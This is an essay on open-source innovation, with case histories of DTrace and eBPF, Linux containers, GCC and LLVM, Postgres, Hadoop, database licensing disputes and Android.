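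In his review, Benkeltoum found only these two in-depth studies of the question, and neither applied Klincewicz's grid to proprietary programs. He then coded a sample himself, leaving out software that companies had released. He classed 55 of the 255 programs, or 22%, as innovative because they added some function to what already existed, compared with 13% in Klincewicz's study. However, most of his sample came from a list of programs to test on ReactOS, a free imitation of Windows, and he counted emulators, which reproduce old machines in software, as innovative.

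Experts don't agree much on these labels either. Benkeltoum asked 125 of them to assess 25 programs. On average, 69% agreed that the programs he had coded as offering a new use did offer one, but 41% said the same of those he had coded as alternatives to existing products. With that much disagreement, a gap of ten percentage points between two studies could easily come from differences in coding.

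Mike Gualtieri of the analyst firm Forrester wrote that open source "never seems to be the innovator" and instead undermines prices for established technology. Stephen O'Grady of RedMonk, a rival firm, replied in October 2011 that innovation depended on incentives rather than the licence. He pointed out that companies had written many successful open programs to solve their own problems, not to sell them. The programs he listed are better evidence about motives than about originality. They include Git, which Linus Torvalds wrote to replace the proprietary BitKeeper, and Hadoop, which followed designs that Google had published. LLVM and Postgres, which both began at universities, are stronger counterexamples to Gualtieri's claim.

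Lambardi (2009) modelled the incentives to innovate in a market with two software firms. An open firm in the model gives away its main program, earns money from complements and gets development help from users. A market with one open firm can produce more innovation than one with two proprietary firms if one firm starts far ahead, but two proprietary firms may innovate more if they start close together. The second result gives some support to Valloppillil's worry about parity, though it comes from firms' investment choices rather than from the coordination of volunteers.

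### The projects nobody counts

Klincewicz studied the most active projects, but Asay (2005), in *Research*, reported that 89,557 of the projects registered on SourceForge, or 81%, were inactive. Schweik and English (2012), in *Internet Success*, classified 107,747 SourceForge projects as they stood in 2006. They found that developers had abandoned 35% before releasing anything and another 28% after a first release. Only 15% had succeeded, and the rest were too recent to judge.

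Schweik and English set a low standard for success, requiring only three releases spread over at least six months and more than ten downloads. Even so, developers had abandoned more than four projects for every one that met it. The researchers checked 300 classifications by hand and found errors in about 6%, so misclassification doesn't explain the result.

Abandonment is much rarer among well-known projects. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, which later replaced SourceForge as the main host. The core developers had abandoned 16% of them, and new developers had revived 41% of those. *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (2025) cites one study in which more than half of 1,127 projects became inactive within four years, and another in which 15% of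 widely used JavaScript packages lost their maintainers within six years.

Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned*, followed 18,247 scientific projects and found that they outlived comparable non-scientific ones. Participation by government staff was associated with longer survival, while participation by academics was associated with shorter survival in newer projects. *Beyond the Grave* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research, however, that counts of recent activity routinely fail to distinguish dormant projects from abandoned ones.

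None of these figures separates original projects from copies, so they can't give a success rate for open innovation. Klincewicz and Miyazaki (2005), in *How innovative is open source software?*, wrote that nobody keeps track of innovative open projects whose founders gave up because they couldn't attract enough help. They believed that open projects die more often than commercial ones, which companies may keep going because of existing customers or money already spent. A fair comparison is difficult because anyone can register an open project in a few minutes and it stays public after it is abandoned, while a company's cancelled prototypes usually leave no public trace. The known failures therefore make open development look worse than proprietary development, although the famous successes have the opposite effect.

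### Tracing a live system

Since the counts can't settle what happens after parity, individual technologies have to. Cantrill's debugger is a good place to start. An administrator whose server has slowed down needs to find out what the kernel is doing, but often can't stop the machine to look. Researchers had already inserted probes into running kernels. Cantrill and two colleagues at Sun, Mike Shapiro and Adam Leventhal, made the technique safe enough for computers in commercial use. Their tool, DTrace, entered the development version of Solaris in 2003 and came out with Solaris 10 in January 2005. It works in four steps:

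1. The administrator writes a short program, for example to count disk writes by each application, and chooses a kernel function to watch.
2. DTrace replaces an instruction in that function with one that diverts the processor to the administrator's program. Functions that nobody is watching run at full speed.
3. A small interpreter runs the program. It checks memory accesses and forbids loops, so a mistake shouldn't crash or freeze the machine.
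4. DTrace adds up the results inside the kernel and hands over only the totals.

Linux gained a way to insert probes in October 2004, but it still lacked a language as safe as DTrace's for using them. Sun published DTrace's source code in January 2005, under a licence widely considered incompatible with Linux's. Apple and FreeBSD adopted the code within four years. Linux developers, supported by Red Hat, IBM and Intel, wrote a substitute called SystemTap, but many administrators didn't trust it on important machines. Linux therefore stayed behind DTrace for about a decade, although Valloppillil had expected matching existing software to be the easy part for open-source developers.

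The solution came from networking. In 1992 two researchers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory had designed the Berkeley Packet Filter, which runs tiny programs inside the kernel to select network traffic. Alexei Starovoitov, an engineer at the networking start-up PLUMgrid, extended it into a general tool, eBPF. The kernel examines the possible paths through an eBPF program before running it, and rejects any program that might never finish or might touch forbidden memory. It then usually translates the program into fast machine code. Linux accepted the main parts of eBPF in 2014 and let eBPF programs attach to kernel probes in 2015. By the end of 2016, 13 years after Sun, Linux could do most of what DTrace did.

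Linux then moved ahead. DTrace mainly observes a system, but eBPF programs can also control one by redirecting network traffic, blocking suspicious actions and, since November 2024, deciding which task a processor runs next. In 2021, Microsoft started a project to bring eBPF to Windows, and Oracle, which had bought Sun, rebuilt its Linux version of DTrace on top of eBPF. This fits Raymond's account fairly well. One engineer had an idea, others found uses for it, and proprietary companies followed, although most of the people who did the work were salaried.

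### From jails to Kubernetes

Containers are a harder test because they required changes throughout the kernel. A container is a group of programs with its own view of the files, processes and network on a machine. It shares the machine's kernel with other containers, so it uses fewer computing resources than a virtual machine, which runs its own operating system.

An open project released the first widely used version. Poul-Henning Kamp wrote "jails" for FreeBSD with support from a hosting company that wanted to give customers control over their part of a shared server. FreeBSD released them in March 2000, less than two years after Valloppillil's memo. Jails built on a much older Unix command that restricts a program to one part of the file system. Sun developed the idea further in Solaris Zones, which came out with DTrace in Solaris 10.

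Linux took longer to add similar isolation and did so piecemeal. Its developers began separating programs' views of the file system in 2002 and finished the corresponding work on user accounts only in 2013. Google ran many different jobs on each of its machines, so in 2006 its engineers started writing control groups, which limit how much processor time and memory a set of programs can use. Linux adopted them in January 2008. The slow pace supports Valloppillil's narrower prediction about architectural change, although FreeBSD's success with jails suggests that not all open projects had this difficulty.

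A small hosting company, dotCloud, released Docker in March 2013. Docker packages an application together with the files it needs into an image that runs on almost any Linux machine, and lets people share these images through a public library. Linux already had the features Docker used to isolate applications. Microsoft announced a partnership with Docker in 2014 and included container support in Windows Server 2016.

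A company with thousands of containers also needs software to decide which machine runs each one. Google had used a private system called Borg for this since about 2004. In June 2014 it released Kubernetes, new code that drew on its experience with Borg. Users declare what they want, such as five running copies of a program, and Kubernetes keeps comparing this with what is running and starts or stops containers to match. Amazon already sold its own container service but added one for Kubernetes in 2018, and VMware built Kubernetes into its main proprietary product in 2020.

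| Capability | Who had it first | When an open project had it | Who set the pace later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe tracing of live systems | Sun: DTrace, 2003 (proprietary until 2005) | Linux: eBPF, 2014–2016 | Linux developers |
| Isolation within one kernel | FreeBSD: jails, 2000 (open) | Linux: in stages, 2002–2013 | Sun with Zones from 2005, then Linux developers |
| Resource limits for groups of programs | Mainframe and Unix vendors, before 2006 (proprietary) | Google's control groups in Linux, 2008 | Linux developers, many at large companies |
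| Shareable application images | dotCloud: Docker, 2013 (open) | 2013 | Docker and other open projects |
| Running containers across many machines | Google: Borg, about 2004 (private) | Google: Kubernetes, 2014 | Kubernetes developers, at first mainly from Google |

These cases are famous partly because Linux did well in them, but it did less well with the file system on Cantrill's list. Sun released ZFS, which detects and repairs damaged data, in 2005. Linux's closest equivalent, Btrfs, began at Oracle in 2007, and Red Hat removed it from its main commercial product in 2019. Many Linux users instead install OpenZFS, which descends from Sun's code. After Oracle, by then the owner of ZFS, stopped publishing its changes in 2010, open developers forked the code and continued the work, but they started from a finished design.

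These cases contradict the claim that open projects stop at parity. They also suggest that Valloppillil overestimated the management needed to start something new, since jails, eBPF and Docker each began with one programmer or a small company. His view fits Kubernetes better, because it depends on paid engineers from many firms, formal working groups and an elected steering committee, which companies were willing to pay for. Schrape (2017) describes open-source development as a key part of the innovation strategies of all major IT providers, which was hardly true when Valloppillil wrote about hobbyists.

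Despite its market success, Kubernetes also started well behind the frontier. Its first full release, in 2015, supported clusters of about 100 machines, while a typical cluster on Borg, Google's internal system, had around 10,000. Borg gave the designers of Kubernetes a known target, although few people outside Google had seen it.

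## Compilers and databases, 1974 to 2026

Linus Torvalds could write Linux in his spare time partly because he already had a free compiler, GCC. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can execute. An optimizing compiler also rewrites the program to run faster without changing its results. Compilers allow an unusually direct comparison of open and proprietary software, because anyone can compile the same program with an open compiler and a proprietary one, then time both versions. Databases are harder to compare, but proprietary companies copied ideas from Postgres, an open project.

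### GCC catches up

Richard Stallman hoped to avoid writing a compiler for GNU. According to the history on GCC's website, he asked the author of a compiler kit at the Free University in Amsterdam whether GNU could use it. The author replied that the compiler was not free. Stallman then tried to adapt a compiler from Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, but it needed megabytes of stack memory and his Unix machine allowed only 64 kilobytes. He wrote a new compiler and released it on 22 March 1987.

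GCC spread quickly, partly because it was free. Sun had begun selling its programming tools separately from its operating system, and many customers got GCC instead of buying them. Most of GCC's code was also independent of any particular processor, so supporting a new chip mainly meant describing that chip's instructions. By 1990, GCC supported thirteen processor families.

Michael Tiemann, who later co-founded a company that sold support for free software, adapted GCC to Sun's SPARC processor in 1988. His version was 20% slower than Sun's compiler. A SPARC chip can start an instruction before the previous one finishes, unless the new instruction needs the previous one's result. In 1989 Tiemann wrote code that reordered instructions to exploit this, which halved the gap to 10%, and similar work on branches brought GCC within 5% of Sun's compiler. These are his own figures, but he had little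 reason to exaggerate how far behind he was. On older processors such as the VAX, he thought GCC already beat most of its rivals.

One engineer had therefore closed most of a performance gap in about a year. In 1987 he also wrote what he describes as the first compiler to turn C++ directly into machine instructions. Bell Labs, which designed the language, had compiled it by translating it into C first. His compiler is an example, though a narrow one, of an open project doing something first.

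GCC's later progress depended on who controlled the official version. The Free Software Foundation, the charity behind GNU, put stability first, and by the mid-1990s contributors had years of finished improvements that it hadn't accepted. In August 1997 several of them combined their separate forks into a project called EGCS. They complained in their announcement that it was "almost as if we each had a proprietary compiler". EGCS developed faster than the original, and in April 1999 the foundation made it the official GCC.

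### A sixteen-year lag

GCC took much longer to catch up on static single assignment (SSA) form. This is a way of rewriting a program inside the compiler so that each variable gets its value in only one place. A three-line program shows the idea:

| Original | SSA form |
|---|---|
| `total = 5` | `total1 = 5` |
| `total = total + 2` | `total2 = total1 + 2` |
| `price = total * 3` | `price1 = total2 * 3` |

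In the original, `total` is 5 after the first line and 7 after the second, so the compiler has to work out which value reaches the third. In SSA form each value has its own name, so the compiler can replace `total1` with 5 wherever it appears, calculate that `total2` is 7 and `price1` is 21, and delete the first two lines if nothing else uses their values.

When a program branches, the compiler needs an extra line where the paths meet. Suppose a shop's program sets `total` to 4 for members and 6 for everyone else. The compiler names these values `total1` and `total2`, and after the branch it adds `total3 = φ(total1, total2)`, where φ (phi) stands for the value from whichever path the program took. This line helps the compiler keep track of values and never appears in the finished program. If the compiler can prove that every customer is a member, then `total3` must be 4, and it can remove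 the test. *Tree SSA* (Novillo, 2003) describes an optimizer that took an example program with two function calls, a condition and several calculations, and reduced its main part to one line that printed 0, 19 and 5.

Compilers could do much of this before SSA, but slowly. Kenneth Zadeck and Mark Wegman, two of SSA's inventors, describe the older method in their foreword to *SSA-based Compiler Design* (Rastello and Bouchez Tichadou, 2022). The compiler worked out every relevant fact at every point in the program, changed something, and then had to start the analysis again. It also had to link each variable's assignments to its uses. If a program assigns a variable in ten alternative places and later uses it in ten others, there are 100 possible links, but placing a φ where the paths meet reduces them to 20.

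SSA form came out of work at IBM in the 1980s. In *The Development of Static Single Assignment Form*, Zadeck recalls that he and Wegman were at first only trying to speed up one optimization. A colleague, Barry Rosen, disliked the extra assignments they inserted and proposed "phony functions" instead. The name became φ because that was easier to publish. Cytron, Ferrante and colleagues described an efficient way to construct the form in an October 1988 report, *An Efficient Method of Computing Static Single Assignment Form*. Their full journal version, *Efficiently Computing Static Single Assignment Form and the Control Dependence Graph*, followed in 1991.

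GCC adopted SSA much later. Diego Novillo worked at Red Hat, but in *Design and Implementation of Tree SSA* he writes that the effort began as a one-person hobby project. GCC's *SSA for Trees* listed twenty contributors by the time it announced the merger into the main code in May 2004. Version 4.0, the first release with the new optimizer, came out on 22 April 2005 (Mitchell 2005, *GCC 4.0.0 has been released*), sixteen and a half years after the October 1988 report.

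The delay came mainly from GCC's design, not from secrecy, since anyone could read the papers. GCC's optimizer worked on a low-level form of the program that had already lost most information about arrays, data types and the original variables. The earlier form kept that information, but each language had its own version with its own rules. Novillo pointed out that an expression such as `b = a + ++a` gave different results in GCC's versions of C and Java, so an optimizer would have needed to know the rules of every language. The developers first had to design two new representations that all languages could share. Microsoft's 1998 memo predicted that open projects would find this sort of deep architectural change hardest. According to the project page, patents also kept GCC from using one well-known method of analysing pointers.

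Still, sixteen years overstates GCC's lag behind proprietary compilers. Zadeck says that IBM didn't let the inventors transfer SSA form to its own products, but that Apollo, DEC, HP, Silicon Graphics and Sun all used it to some extent, though he gives no dates for their products. Engineers at Silicon Graphics published an SSA method for removing repeated calculations in 1997, and GCC's developers implemented it, which suggests a lag of at least eight years behind the best vendors. The consequences for users were modest, since Zadeck estimates that SSA improved compiled programs by only a few percent over the older techniques. He thinks the bigger gain was in the speed of the compiler itself.

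### LLVM and the end of Intel's own compiler

In 2000 Chris Lattner, a graduate student, and his supervisor Vikram Adve started LLVM at the University of Illinois. They could build it around SSA form from the beginning, with no old design to convert.

The centre of LLVM is its intermediate representation, a simple language between the ones people write and the ones processors execute. Ten programming languages and ten processors would need 100 separate translators if each pair had its own. With a common language in the middle, they need 20, and any improvement to the shared optimizer helps all 100 combinations. Compiler writers had discussed this arrangement since 1958, and GCC already used a similar one internally. But GCC's middle layer was hard to use without the rest of GCC, partly because the Free Software Foundation feared that companies would attach proprietary parts to it. Lattner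 and Adve wrote LLVM as a set of libraries that other programs could call, and documented the representation. The inventors of new languages such as Rust, Swift and Julia could then write only the translator into LLVM's representation and use its mature optimizer.

Apple hired Lattner in 2005 and built a team around LLVM. It also paid for much of Clang, which translates C and C++ into LLVM's representation. LLVM's licence lets a company keep its changes private, while GCC's requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source code. LLVM's terms suited Apple and were a large part of why FreeBSD also switched from GCC. In 2011 programs compiled with GCC still ran about 10% faster on average than those compiled with LLVM, but by 2013 their speeds were roughly equal.

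Proprietary vendors then began replacing their own compilers with ones based on LLVM. Nvidia switched its compiler for graphics chips in 2012, Arm followed in 2014, and IBM, where SSA form was developed, started moving its C and C++ compilers in 2021. Microsoft still develops its own compiler.

Intel is the most telling case because it had spent three decades writing compilers for its own processors. Intel (2021) announced that it had finished moving its C and C++ compilers to LLVM, and published speed comparisons on one of its server processors:

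| Comparison | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| GCC and Sun's compiler, 1988 | GCC 20% slower | Tiemann |
| GCC and Sun's compiler, after work in 1989 | GCC within 5% | Tiemann |
| GCC and Intel's classic compiler, 2021 | Intel's 18% ahead | Intel |
| GCC and Intel's LLVM-based compiler, 2021 | Intel's 41% ahead | Intel |

Intel's figures come from a standard set of programs that work mainly with whole numbers. Differences in memory management may also have affected the results, because Intel used one memory-management library with its own compilers and another with GCC. The new compiler did slightly worse than the classic one on some other tests, but it seems to have been good enough for Intel to stop developing the classic one. Slides from a later Intel workshop list the classic compilers as "end-of-life", with no further bug fixes and no optimization for newer processors.

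Intel builds its compiler on the open-source LLVM and expects it to outperform the standard version of LLVM on Intel chips. It doesn't contribute every optimization back, because some are too new or too specific to its hardware. The most capable compiler for those chips was therefore a proprietary product built on an open base.

LLVM is widely used, and it has matched GCC and, on most tests, Intel's classic compiler. SSA form and the idea of a common intermediate language both predate it, but its reusable libraries were an advance. It also leads in one important respect, because vendors and language designers now do much of their new work in it. Many of the people doing that work, however, are employed by Apple, Intel, Google and other large companies.

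### System R, Ingres and Oracle

Commercial databases began with ideas from published research. In 1970 Edgar Codd of IBM proposed storing data in tables and letting people ask for what they wanted while the database worked out how to find it. IBM started a project called System R in 1974 to test whether such a database could run fast enough. Its researchers designed the query language SQL and a planner that estimated how much work each way of answering a question would take and picked the one that needed the least. They published most of what they learned.

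At about the same time, Michael Stonebraker and Eugene Wong at Berkeley read Codd's papers and built a database system called Ingres. They supplied the source code to other universities for little more than the price of a tape. One of their programmers, Robert Epstein, later co-founded Sybase, whose code became the first version of Microsoft SQL Server.

In 1977, Larry Ellison and two colleagues founded the company that became Oracle. They based their first SQL database on IBM's papers and began selling it in 1979, two years before IBM sold one. Ellison wanted it to be fully compatible with IBM's System R, but IBM kept that system's error codes secret. So the most successful proprietary database company began as a follower too, and what it could copy depended on what IBM chose to publish.

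### What Postgres originated

Stonebraker's next system, Postgres, reversed the usual direction of copying. Joseph Hellerstein worked on it as a student, so he writes about it affectionately in *Looking Back at Postgres* (Hellerstein, 2019), but he is also frank about what didn't work.

Databases in the early 1980s handled mostly numbers and text. Engineers who designed computer chips wanted to store polygons and find the ones that overlapped. The database had no polygon type, so it could only send all the records to the engineer's program, which had to search them for overlaps. Postgres let users define a new data type, such as a polygon, and a function for it, such as "overlaps". The database could then run the function where the data was stored.

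That saved moving the data, but without an index the database still had to check every polygon. The usual kind of index, a B-tree, sorts values along a single line, which doesn't help much with two-dimensional shapes. Antonin Guttman, another of Stonebraker's students, had designed the R-tree, which groups nearby shapes into boxes and those boxes into larger ones. A search can then skip every box outside the area of interest. Postgres let people add new kinds of index like this one and specify for its planner which functions each could speed up.

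Proprietary companies later adopted ideas from Postgres. Stonebraker founded Illustra to sell a version of Postgres, and Informix bought the company for an estimated $400 million, largely for this ability to add types and functions. Oracle responded with advertising about the danger of running users' code inside a database. A faulty function could indeed crash the system, and Postgres's designers had not worried much about security. Today all the major vendors support user-defined functions, with better protection. A Postgres student also developed a method for planning queries across several processors, which chooses the best plan for one processor and then divides up the work. Hellerstein adds that this method became standard in the industry.

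This is probably the clearest case in software history of an open project originating something new. However, Berkeley students and staff programmers did that work, and the volunteers came later.

### What failed, and what the volunteers added

Several of Postgres's ideas did not survive. Stonebraker disliked write-ahead logging, which commercial databases used to protect data against crashes. It records each change in a log before making it, so that the database can replay the log after a failure. Postgres instead kept every old version of every record. This made recovery simple and allowed "time travel", which let users see the data as it had been at an earlier date. But the design never performed well. Volunteers eventually removed time travel, and in 2001 they added a conventional write-ahead log.

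A system of automatic rules worked for small cases, but the rules interacted in confusing ways as people added more of them, and the volunteers later rewrote the system entirely. One student spent a couple of years on a project to run a file system on top of the database, but the project was abandoned in practice. Hellerstein had written code to help the planner handle slow user-defined functions. Neil Conway, a volunteer who later became Hellerstein's doctoral student, deleted all of it because hardly anyone had such functions yet.

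As the university project ended, two students, Andrew Yu and Jolly Chen, replaced Postgres's own query language with SQL. Outside programmers adopted the code in the mid-1990s and called it PostgreSQL. Stonebraker has described them as a "pick-up team of volunteers" who had no connection with him or Berkeley. They first made the system stable, then reworked the planner, the indexes and the storage system.

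Much of this was catching up. In 1999, for example, PostgreSQL began letting people read a consistent snapshot of the data while others changed it. Oracle had offered something similar since the mid-1980s. Mike Olson, a former member of the Berkeley team, suggested using an existing storage system instead, but the volunteers declined. According to Hellerstein, one of them won the argument because he badly wanted to build the snapshot system and was willing to do the work.

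The volunteers did move ahead in some areas. Snapshots allow a rare kind of error. Suppose a hospital must always have at least one doctor on call, and the only two on call try to sign off at once. Each request's snapshot shows the other doctor still on call, so the database approves both and nobody is left. In 2008 researchers published an efficient way to detect such conflicts. In 2011 PostgreSQL became the first production database to include it, thanks to Kevin Grittner, a programmer for Wisconsin's courts, and Dan Ports, a graduate student at MIT. In 2018 Hellerstein wrote that PostgreSQL had features that commercial products often lacked, although he still thought it slow at processing large numbers of transactions. Its basic structure had changed so little that someone who knew the current code could find their way around the 1991 version.

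PostgreSQL's largest gap was in spreading one database across many machines. Companies filled it with proprietary forks, which PostgreSQL's licence allows. Netezza, founded in 1999, combined PostgreSQL code with custom hardware, and IBM bought it for $1.7 billion. ParAccel's fork became the basis of Redshift, Amazon's service for analysing large amounts of data. The firms that built on Postgres sold for more than $2.6 billion in total. Some of this work later became open source. Greenplum's owner released Greenplum's code in 2015, twelve years after the company was founded, and Citus released a similar extension in 2016. Hellerstein thinks it's a shame that nobody did this work openly in the early 2000s.

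A small Swedish company released MySQL in 1995, and website developers liked it because it was fast, simple and usually free to use. Early versions lacked transactions, which make a group of changes succeed or fail together, so it was technically well behind Oracle and in some ways behind PostgreSQL, but it still became the most widely used open database. Sun bought the company for $1 billion in 2008, and Oracle acquired it along with Sun in 2010. By then Michael Widenius, one of MySQL's founders, had started a fork called MariaDB.

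### Hadoop, built from Google's papers

Google needed to process more web pages than any database of the time could handle cheaply. In early 2003, its engineers wrote a program called MapReduce to split such jobs among thousands of ordinary machines. To count how often each word appears on the web, for instance, each machine counts the words on its share of the pages. The machines then send all their counts for a given word to one machine, which adds them up. A programmer writes only the counting and adding steps, while MapReduce distributes the work and repeats any part that a broken machine fails to finish.

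Google published a paper on its file system in October 2003 and another on MapReduce in December 2004, but didn't release the code for either. Doug Cutting and Mike Cafarella were building an open web search engine, Nutch, and couldn't get it to run reliably on more than a few machines. They wrote their own versions of both systems from the papers, and by mid-2005 Nutch was running on MapReduce. Cutting joined Yahoo in early 2006, where a team developed the code further under the name Hadoop.

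About 22 months of the lag came before Google published its paper, and only about half a year came after. Open developers could build the system once they knew what to build, so the timing depended on when Google chose to publish. They likewise imitated Google's Bigtable database in HBase after Google described it in a 2006 paper. Google didn't describe Borg in detail until 2015, and Google's own engineers created the open counterpart, Kubernetes.

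Access to a published design also didn't bring equal performance. In 2008 Yahoo used Hadoop on 910 machines to sort a terabyte of data in 209 seconds, a record at the time. A few months later Google sorted a terabyte in 68 seconds on 1,000 machines.

Open developers may even have taken a detour by following the papers. Stonebraker and David DeWitt, another database researcher, called MapReduce "a major step backwards" in 2008. Hellerstein sees it as a mixture of Postgres-style user-defined code and parallel methods from older databases, with a minor innovation in how it restarted failed work. He thinks parallel versions of Postgres were already more practical for most customers by about 2007. He helped develop software for one of them, so he isn't neutral, but by 2018 nearly all large-scale data systems did mainly run SQL with user-defined functions. Google itself had largely stopped using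 MapReduce by 2014, while many companies were still installing Hadoop.

### Half of the attention

The most quoted evidence that open databases have won comes from DB-Engines, a website that has ranked databases by popularity since 2012. *Exploring the trend towards open source database management systems* (Gelbmann, 2016) put the open-source share of the total score at 46%. Gelbmann's later article, *Open source database management systems are now more popular than commercial offerings* (2021), reported that the share rose from 35.5% in early 2013 to 50.1% in January 2021. Linuxiac's *Oracle, MySQL, and SQL Server Remain the World's Most Popular Databases* gives the most recent figure, in the low to mid 50s, so growth has slowed considerably.

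DB-Engines scores each database by combining the number of search results and searches for it, questions on programmers' forums, job advertisements, professional profiles and mentions on social media. The scores reflect how much people talk about a database, according to zatoima (2026), who analysed them. They don't count installations or measure speed or reliability. A confusing product can generate more questions than one that works without trouble, and a company may advertise for Oracle specialists because it can't easily stop using Oracle.

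Ranking by revenue produces different leaders. Redgate's *What are the top database platforms in 2026* (2026) compares the DB-Engines ranking with one from the research firm Gartner, which ranks vendors by sales. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google lead Gartner's list, which counts PostgreSQL only as part of services that companies sell. Oracle, MySQL, SQL Server and PostgreSQL lead the DB-Engines list, in an order that had not changed for a year.

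The definition of "open" also matters. Gelbmann counted any system whose source code people could download, including some, such as MongoDB, whose licences the Open Source Initiative doesn't accept. Open systems led by only 0.2 percentage points in January 2021, so counting MongoDB as commercial would have reversed the result. DB-Engines' *Popularity of open source DBMS versus commercial DBMS* (2025) lists the five most popular systems of each kind. The open ones had 49% of the combined score of all ten, and counting MongoDB as commercial would reduce that to 40%.

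The growth in the open share came mostly from newer kinds of database, such as those that store whole documents instead of rows in tables. In Gelbmann's 2016 analysis, these types were the fastest growing and the most likely to be open. Some of the best-known systems, including HBase and Cassandra, followed designs that Google and Amazon had published, so this growth doesn't necessarily show that open developers were leading in new fields. More recently, some successful newcomers have been proprietary. In January 2021, seven of the ten most popular databases counted as open. By June 2025 six did, and Snowflake and Databricks, both commercial services for analysing large amounts of data, ranked sixth and twelfth.

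### Closing the licence, and opening it again

MongoDB, Elastic and Redis each depended mainly on one company, which employed most of the developers. These companies gave their databases away and earned money from support, extra features and, increasingly, hosted services. Amazon and other cloud companies could offer hosted versions too. They already had customers and machines, and they didn't have to pay for most of the development.

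In October 2018 MongoDB adopted the Server Side Public License, which requires anyone who offers the database as a service to publish the source code of everything used to run that service, including the software for backups and monitoring. Few cloud companies would agree to that, and MongoDB presumably intended to deter them. The Open Source Initiative doesn't regard the licence as open source, because it discriminates against one kind of use. Moonshot's terms for hosting its Kimi K3 AI model deal with much the same problem, which is that other companies can sell a developer's work as a service.

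Amazon responded in January 2019 with DocumentDB, a service that accepts MongoDB's commands. In January 2021, Elastic announced restrictive terms for Elasticsearch, a search engine that Amazon also hosted. Within a week Amazon said it would fork the last open version, and the fork became OpenSearch. Redis restricted its licence in March 2024, and eight days later the Linux Foundation announced Valkey, a fork backed by Amazon, Google and Oracle.

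Both companies later partly reversed course. Elastic in August 2024 and Redis in May 2025 added a recognised open-source licence, the AGPL, as an option alongside their restrictive licences. The AGPL requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to share the changes. MongoDB made no such change in those years. It had no major fork to compete with, perhaps because it had used the AGPL before 2018, and cloud companies find that licence less attractive than the permissive ones Elastic and Redis had used.

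PostgreSQL has avoided this kind of dispute because no single company owns it. Several companies pay people to work on it, and a firm can close its own version without closing the main project. Shared ownership also makes a licence hard to change, even when everybody agrees. LLVM's developers began moving to a new licence in 2019, had to get permission from past contributors, and finished only in November 2026.

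The open-source licences worked as their supporters had hoped, since nobody could withdraw the versions already released, but they did not provide money to develop the next version. For Elasticsearch and Redis, that money came largely from the cloud companies whose use of the free code had started the dispute. Gartner's figures suggest that these companies could afford it. Amazon rose from seventh place in database revenue in 2013 to first by 2022, and much of what it sells in that market is its own hosted versions of MySQL, PostgreSQL and other open databases.

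## Android: open code developed by one company, 2005 to 2026

Like the cloud companies that backed forks of Elasticsearch and Redis, Google pays for Android's open code with money it earns elsewhere. It bought a small phone-software company in 2005. Its own engineers then wrote most of an operating system on top of the Linux kernel, and Google let phone makers use it for free.

### Before and after the iPhone

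Few people noticed the purchase. Andy Rubin, the start-up's co-founder, said little about what it was making, and Eric Schmidt, who then ran Google, joked that he had scarcely noticed the purchase himself (Fortune, 2011). By early 2006 Google's engineers were writing software for two phones. One, code-named Sooner, had no touchscreen and was a variation on a device that the Taiwanese company HTC already sold. The other, Dream, had a touchscreen and mostly new hardware, so it would take longer.

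Apple unveiled the iPhone in January 2007. *Apple’s iPhone forced Google’s Android team to ‘start over’* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2013) quotes a book by the journalist Fred Vogelstein, in which Chris DeSalvo, a Google engineer, watched the webcast and thought "We're going to have to start over." According to the book, which OSNews excerpted, the Android team made Dream its priority within weeks and delayed the launch by a year, to autumn 2008.

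Dianne Hackborn, who joined the team in early 2006, replied in comments on OSNews that DeSalvo's remark was "completely not true". She wrote that the main parts of the system were already in development and that none of those she worked on changed significantly because of the iPhone. Google gave outside developers a first version in November 2007, ten months after Apple's announcement, and she thought that was far too little time to have written it all. She also believed the team had dropped Sooner well before the announcement, though she couldn't recall the dates.

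The two accounts are partly about different things. The underlying software probably survived, while the iPhone changed which phone Google concentrated on and how people would control it. The first Android phone, T-Mobile's G1, still had a slide-out keyboard when it went on sale in October 2008. After that, Google and Apple each adopted features that the other had offered first:

| Feature | Android phones | iPhone |
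|---|---|---|
| Pinching the screen to zoom | February 2010, in Google's own apps | June 2007 |
| Built-in store for outside apps | October 2008 | July 2008 |
| Pull-down list of notifications | October 2008 | October 2011 |
| On-screen keyboards from outside developers | April 2009 | September 2014 |

Some of the features that Android had before Apple already existed on older phones. Phones from Palm and Microsoft's partners could run third-party apps and replacement keyboards, so of these features, the notification list is the most likely to have been new. Hackborn also counted Android's way of managing apps among the features that Apple adopted later, though she had worked on Android's version herself. When memory runs short, the system closes a background app and later restores its saved state, so the user may not notice that it stopped.

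Android's programming interface came largely from Java, a language and set of ready-made functions that belonged to Sun. According to the ABA Journal's *Google's use of Java code was fair use*, Google copied about 11,500 of Java's 2.86 million lines, or 0.4%. Those lines name the functions and specify how to call them, so programmers who knew Java could write Android apps without learning new commands. About a hundred Google engineers then spent more than three years creating the platform. Berkeley's volunteers had done much the same with Unix, keeping its commands and replacing the code behind them.

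### Why a search company paid for phone software

In 2002, three years before Google bought Android, the former Microsoft product manager Joel Spolsky wrote on his website, Joel on Software, that most companies spending heavily on open-source software do so because "it's a good business strategy for them". His argument rests on complements, which are products that people use together. When cars become cheaper, people buy more petrol, so oil companies gain. Similarly, a software company gains if it can commoditize whatever its customers need alongside its own product. Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian had discussed the idea at length in a 1999 book, as *Laws of Tech* notes, and Varian later became Google's chief economist.

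For Google the reasoning goes like this:

1. Google earns most of its money from advertisements that accompany searches. To search away from a desk, people need a phone and an operating system, so both are complements of search.
2. A phone maker that pays nothing for its operating system can charge less. Many makers also sell phones with the same software, so they compete harder on price.
3. Cheaper phones bring more people online, and many of them use Google.
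4. An extra copy of the software costs Google almost nothing, so even a small advertising income from each phone can repay the engineers' salaries.

Google also had a defensive motive, because a company that controlled the phones could send searches elsewhere or charge Google for access. Android Authority reported that Google had paid Apple $1 billion to have its search on the iPhone, apparently 34% of what Google earned from searches there.

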